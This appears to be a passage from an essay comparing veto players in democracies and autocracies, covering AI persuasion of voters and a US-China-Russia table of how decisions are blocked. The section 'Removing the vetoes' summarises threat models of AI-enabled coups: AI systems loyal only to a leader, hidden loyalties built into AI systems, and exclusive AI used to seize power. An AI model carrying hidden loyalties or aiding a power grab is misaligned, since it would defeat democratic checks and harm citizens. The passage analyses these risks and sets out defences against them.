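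A persuader who cannot win over a legislator may help to replace them by persuading voters to elect someone else. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But campaigns cannot pay every voter to have a 14-minute conversation, and opposing campaigns can use AI too. The next election may also be years away, so this route is usually slower than persuading an official.

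### Removing the vetoes

Someone who controls powerful AI might not need to persuade veto players. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They start from the premise that coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse.

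Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design, and use it before others catch up.

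South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law one night in 2024. If he had commanded machines that obeyed any order, instead of soldiers, the members of the National Assembly might never have reached the chamber to vote.

A coup of this kind would work only if AI and robots could replace most of the people a government relies on and nobody stopped their introduction. Replacing an army this way would probably take years, which gives legislators and courts time to object. An elected leader might instead weaken checks on their power gradually, using AI to monitor opponents and draft orders while human officials still do most of the work. Each step could be legal, or at least legally disputed, so there might be no obvious moment to resist.

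A personalist ruler who could use the same technology to replace generals and secret police would have less to fear from a coup and would depend on a smaller winning coalition. But someone who had built a hidden loyalty into his AI systems could remove him without any officer changing sides. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no one person control the systems an army depends on. Dividing control of those systems would add a veto player where an AI-enabled coup would otherwise remove one.

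### Three decisions in three regimes

Harari's comparison works better for some decisions than for others. The table applies it to an executive order, a statute and a constitutional change in three countries. The United States is the consolidated democracy. China under Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012, is the institutionalised autocracy because he shared power with the other members of the party's top committee. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the personalist autocracy.

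| Decision | Country | Who can block it | How soon | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | United States | A federal judge, or two thirds of both chambers of Congress | A judge suspended the citizenship order after 3 days, but the tariffs lasted 324 | The president or a successor, by another order |
| | China under Hu | Other top party leaders, and ministries that object | Usually before the government issues it | The government, if the top leaders agree |
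| | Russia | Nobody by a vote, though officials can obstruct it | After Putin signs it | Putin or a successor |
| Statute | United States | A House majority, 41 senators or the president, and later the courts | Before it passes, or once somebody sues | Congress and the president, or the Supreme Court if it is unconstitutional |
| | China under Hu | Top party leaders, and ministries or legislative leaders that delay it | Before the final vote | The legislature, if the top leaders agree |
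| | Russia | Parliament and the Constitutional Court, but only on paper | In practice, only before Putin has decided | Putin or a successor, through parliament |
| Constitutional change | United States | Just over a third of either chamber, or 13 of the 50 states | Before ratification | Another amendment with the same majorities |
| | China under Hu | Top party leaders and the party's Central Committee | Before the legislature votes | The party leadership, through the legislature |
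| | Russia | Parliament and regional legislatures, but only on paper | In practice, only before Putin has decided | Putin or a successor who controls the same bodies |

The time a decision takes can vary widely. In China, objections to the Property Law kept it in the legislature from 2002 until 2007. Yet in 2003 the government scrapped its rules on detaining migrants three months after a young man, Sun Zhigang, died in custody. Russia's parliament passed a law against "false information" about the army on 4 March 2022, and Putin signed it the same day. His constitutional changes of 2020 took less than six months, although the pandemic delayed a national vote on them. The United States can also be quick when the necessary people agree. In 1971 the states took 100 days to ratify an amendment lowering the voting age to 18.

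For an executive order, a persuader has to convince only the president in both the United States and Russia, though a court may later block the American order. A statute in the United States also requires a House majority and usually 60 senators, while in Russia the persuader still has to convince only Putin. The difference is largest for a constitutional change, which in the United States requires two thirds of both chambers and 38 states. In China under Hu, a persuader would have had to win over enough of the nine members of the party's top committee for any of these decisions, and those members could compare what they had heard.
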